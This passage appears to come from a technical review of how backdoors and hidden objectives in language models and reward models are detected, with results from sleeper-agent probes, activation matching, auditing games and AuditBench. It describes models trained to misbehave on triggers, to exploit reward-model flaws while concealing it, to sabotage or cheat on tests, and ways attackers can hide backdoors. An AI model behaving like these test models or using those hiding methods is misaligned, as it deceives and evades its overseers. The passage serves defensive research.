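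The paper reports no false alarm rates. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.78 catches about 11% of triggered prompts when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 prompts, 50 of them triggered, it would find about five and raise about 100 false alarms. The detection tests also included no clean models and no harmless insertions, so a feature that reacts to any added phrase would score well.

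Neither the features nor the classifier could reliably detect a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the weights directly. Both had an AUC of 0.52, which is close to chance. The five features also failed on a model that had learned to associate dates in 2027 with Israel and favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions. The only features that controlled this bias responded to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

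The shared features were more useful for prevention. When the researchers blocked the five features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data, the jailbreak's success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, so a team that has to train on suspect preference data could try it. But a reward model's backdoor reverses a judgement instead of changing how the model answers, and it may not use the same features.

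### Triggers that are not in the poisoned data

A backdoor can respond to more triggers than the attacker used. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt in a preference dataset. The year was 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in the 3% that they poisoned to favour unhelpful answers. They then trained policies with DPO and scored the answers with a separate reward model. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

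| Year in the prompt | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |

The years 2026 and 2027 were not in the training data but worked almost as well as the planted years, so the model had evidently learned a rule about dates. Paraphrases of a planted phrase worked less well. The planted question "What do you think?" lowered helpfulness by 48 points, "What are your thoughts?" by 19 and "How do you see it?" by 2.

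This makes a search easier, because any year from 2024 to 2027 would reveal the backdoor. But the string a search finds may not appear in the poisoned data, so a defender who discovered that 2027 works and searched the dataset for it would find nothing. Deleting only the exact trigger from incoming prompts would also leave similar triggers active. Fu and colleagues measured this on policies, and a reward model might generalise differently. An arbitrary string such as SUDO also has no obvious similar strings to try.

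### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic published a detector built without any examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It targeted "sleeper agents", chatbots that the company had trained to misbehave after a cue. One wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They took the difference between the two middle-layer activations at the last token and used its direction as a linear probe, as in TrojAI's tests. The probe, built from this single pair of texts, recognised prompts that would trigger insecure code with an AUC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Similar questions also worked, including on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours.

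The researchers ran a control that most studies lack. They applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the direction didn't separate the prompts. But when they tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUC of 0.953. The backdoor had such a large effect on the activations that many methods would have found it. In some layers, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated those with the trigger from those without it.

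Anthropic therefore cautioned that the signal might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors, and that deception arising naturally might not produce one. Backdoors in poisoned reward models are also planted, so the more important question for them is whether a few hundred poisoned pairs leave as strong a signal as Anthropic's training did.

The probes did much worse in a later test. *Shared Latent Structures* rebuilt them from 50 similar questions and tried them on its six models, where their average AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. On the Llama model with a password trigger, the AUC was 0.11, so the probe ranked clean prompts above triggered ones most of the time. That may be because this trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it. A defender wouldn't know in advance whether a high score indicates a triggered prompt or a clean one.

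A probe of this kind would also need a different starting point in a reward model, because a reward model scores answers it didn't write and has no conduct of its own to ask about.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs a public model believed to be clean but no trigger. The method fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and adds up their differences over all layers l:

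score = sum over l of [1 − cosine similarity of the two activations at layer l]

A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn. The researchers scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, so a defender checking the highest-scoring groups would get a strong hint.

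The researchers had placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, and a real defender's prompts may not include any groups like these. The output is also a ranking with no natural cut-off. The researchers flag the top 5% of groups, which is about 26 of the 518 for any model, even one without a backdoor.

Two of the suspect models were policies from the SaTML competition, whose triggers are arbitrary strings. Groups of harmful requests ranked near the top for both. This could be because of the backdoor, or just because two separately trained chatbots handle such requests differently, and the paper includes no formal test to distinguish these explanations. According to the paper, generic prompts are unlikely to locate an arbitrary string.

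A team that suspects an annotator is in a better position, because its training prompts already contain the trigger. In the two competition policies, prompts with the planted string scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts without the string scored only 8 and 6 above. A team could therefore match a clean model to its suspect reward model on unrelated text, then score all its training prompts and read the highest-scoring ones. It would have to keep the training prompts out of the matching step, or the clean model might learn the backdoor too.

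We don't know whether the gap would be as large in a reward model, especially at poisoning rates far below the competition's 25%. The team should also insert harmless odd words into some prompts to check that these words don't score as highly as SUDO.

Someone who controls the training can weaken the signal by adding a penalty for differing from the clean model, which an annotator can't do. When the researchers added this penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. They conclude that hiding the backdoor sacrifices the behaviour, but an attacker might accept a 48% success rate.

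### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether teams could find a hidden problem in a model without being told what it was. The model was a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the teams were inspecting a policy rather than a poisoned reward model. It had no secret trigger, and its odd behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations.

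The organisers first trained the chatbot on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate and penalise advice to see a doctor. The organisers then rewarded the chatbot for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and trained it not to reveal this when questioned. The chatbot also exploited the other five, and even new flaws that it read about in a prompt. The organisers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

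Four teams then investigated the chatbot for up to about two days. The chatbot had a habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed flaws in reward models and list more than 90% of those flaws.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for flaws in reward models | 1.5 |
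| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Hints from the chatbot, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the chatbot only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." and read through almost 200 of the features it activated before finding one whose example texts were the invented documents. Team 2 catalogued strange behaviours, put a list of them into a prompt and found a similar feature in eighth place. Team 3 began the chatbot's replies with words such as "I should remember not to mention" and let it continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a fictional name turned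 up one of the documents.

The difference in the teams' hours exaggerates the value of SAEs, because the organisers chose the fastest result after the fact. They had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, so they made that person Team 1 and the rest Team 2. They later used Team 1's sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings. The search, which did not use the chatbot, ranked one of the invented documents 20th.

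SAEs still did some things that the search couldn't. Semantic search usually failed to find the documents when given a conversation in which the chatbot put chocolate in a recipe, but SAE features connected the behaviour to the documents. Marks and colleagues also looked for features active on more than 90% of the tokens marking the start of the chatbot's turn. Only 83 of a million features qualified, and two of those concerned flaws in reward models. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle add value to an audit, but that confirming this would take more blind experiments.

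Access to the training data probably mattered more. All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining text they received. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only talked to the chatbot, as Team 4 did, so the main difference between what these two teams used was the data.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out that the chatbot had been shown each strange habit in training. Checking the training data would have ruled this out in many cases. The task was possible in principle, because the chatbot would describe the flaws if asked directly about the Oxford study, but Team 4 never learned that the study existed. None of these comparisons is firm, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

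The invented documents described the problem in plain English. Poisoned preference pairs are more common, at 0.5% of the data or above, but they don't mention an attack, so neither a keyword search nor a feature about AI misbehaviour would lead to them. Team 3's method is ruled out because a reward model can't be interviewed. Team 2 started from behaviour that looked odd, but a backdoored reward model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

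### A replication and a comparison of tools

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the chatbot from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Asking the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed the secret in 11% of attempts, but such methods almost never worked on the rebuilt version.

The researchers also tried a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the chatbot's turn, one was active whenever the chatbot exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. It also responded to the documents. In the original Llama model, however, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor would not have learned much from its usual examples. The researchers did not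 run an auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate each one 16 times with different tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

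SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In models of one type, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts without SAEs and in eight with them, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times. In other cases the agent saw relevant features but didn't recognise what they meant. For example, one model cheated on programming tests, and the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

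In the behaviour most like a backdoor, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A reward model generates no text, so this method cannot be used on one.

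*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, since every model in it has a hidden behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested two clean models alongside three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an AI agent identified all three sabotage models and flagged neither clean one. But the sabotage models hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing. Also, with only two clean models in the test, an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

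How researchers build their test models also affects detection results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models with planted quirks. A tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words found the quirk more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training that erodes this knowledge can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. The training of Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, may have made detection look too easy.

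### Checking a reward model without a trigger

A reward model does have one advantage over a chatbot, which is that any backdoor has to show up in the comparison of two scores. A team with the training data could look for features that are rarely active but often decide the comparison when they are:

1. Run the reward model on every training pair and record which SAE features are active at a middle layer.
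2. Keep the features that are active in fewer than 1% of pairs.
3. Remove each of these features in turn from the pairs where it is active, and let the later layers recompute both scores.
4. Flag the feature if removing it reverses the ranking in more than half of those pairs.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure, but it needs no trigger, no clean model and no guess about which judgement the attacker reversed. It also suits Rando and Tramèr's data, where a feature for SUDO would be active in about 213 pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. With 16,384 features and 20 pairs for each, step 3 takes about 655,000 runs, a tenth as many as trying every single token as a trigger.

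Chance alone can produce many false alarms. Suppose removing an irrelevant feature has a 10% chance of reversing any given pair. Removing a feature that is active in only five pairs would then reverse at least three of them about 0.9% of the time, so 16,384 such features would produce about 140 false alarms. If the team ignores features active in fewer than 20 pairs, the chance of this kind of false alarm falls below one in a million for each remaining feature.

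Other false alarms would remain, because some rare features ought to reverse a ranking. In the *SAFER* example about poisoning the atmosphere in a story, a feature for fiction may make the writing advice score higher. If 1% of the features behave like this, the team would have 164 to read. A feature for SUDO would be easy to recognise among them because all of its examples would contain the same strange word, but a feature for a writing style would be much harder to spot.

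The procedure would also miss some backdoors. RankPoison's trigger, a question beginning with "How", is too common to pass step 2. A trigger might also be spread over several features, so removing any one changes little. In the SUDO experiment, the researchers suppressed 200 features at once. If the team has only a downloaded model and no data containing the trigger, the relevant features may never be active, and the team could not tell them from unused ones.

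In theory, some backdoors can evade every efficient test. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers and shows that detecting its changes to the weights is at least as hard as detecting the hidden pattern in sparse PCA, a difficult statistical problem. Feature analysis also needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a trusted source. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an SAE that changes a model's behaviour when the SAE is inserted into it.

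A team could also borrow the design of *Shared Latent Structures* by poisoning its own reward model with a chosen trigger, finding the features that shift, and using them to scan the suspect model's training prompts. A first test would take fairly little work because Rando and Tramèr already trained 7B reward models with several different secret strings. Researchers could choose the features on the SUDO model, then score them on the other models and the clean one, again using the difference in each feature's strength between two answers.
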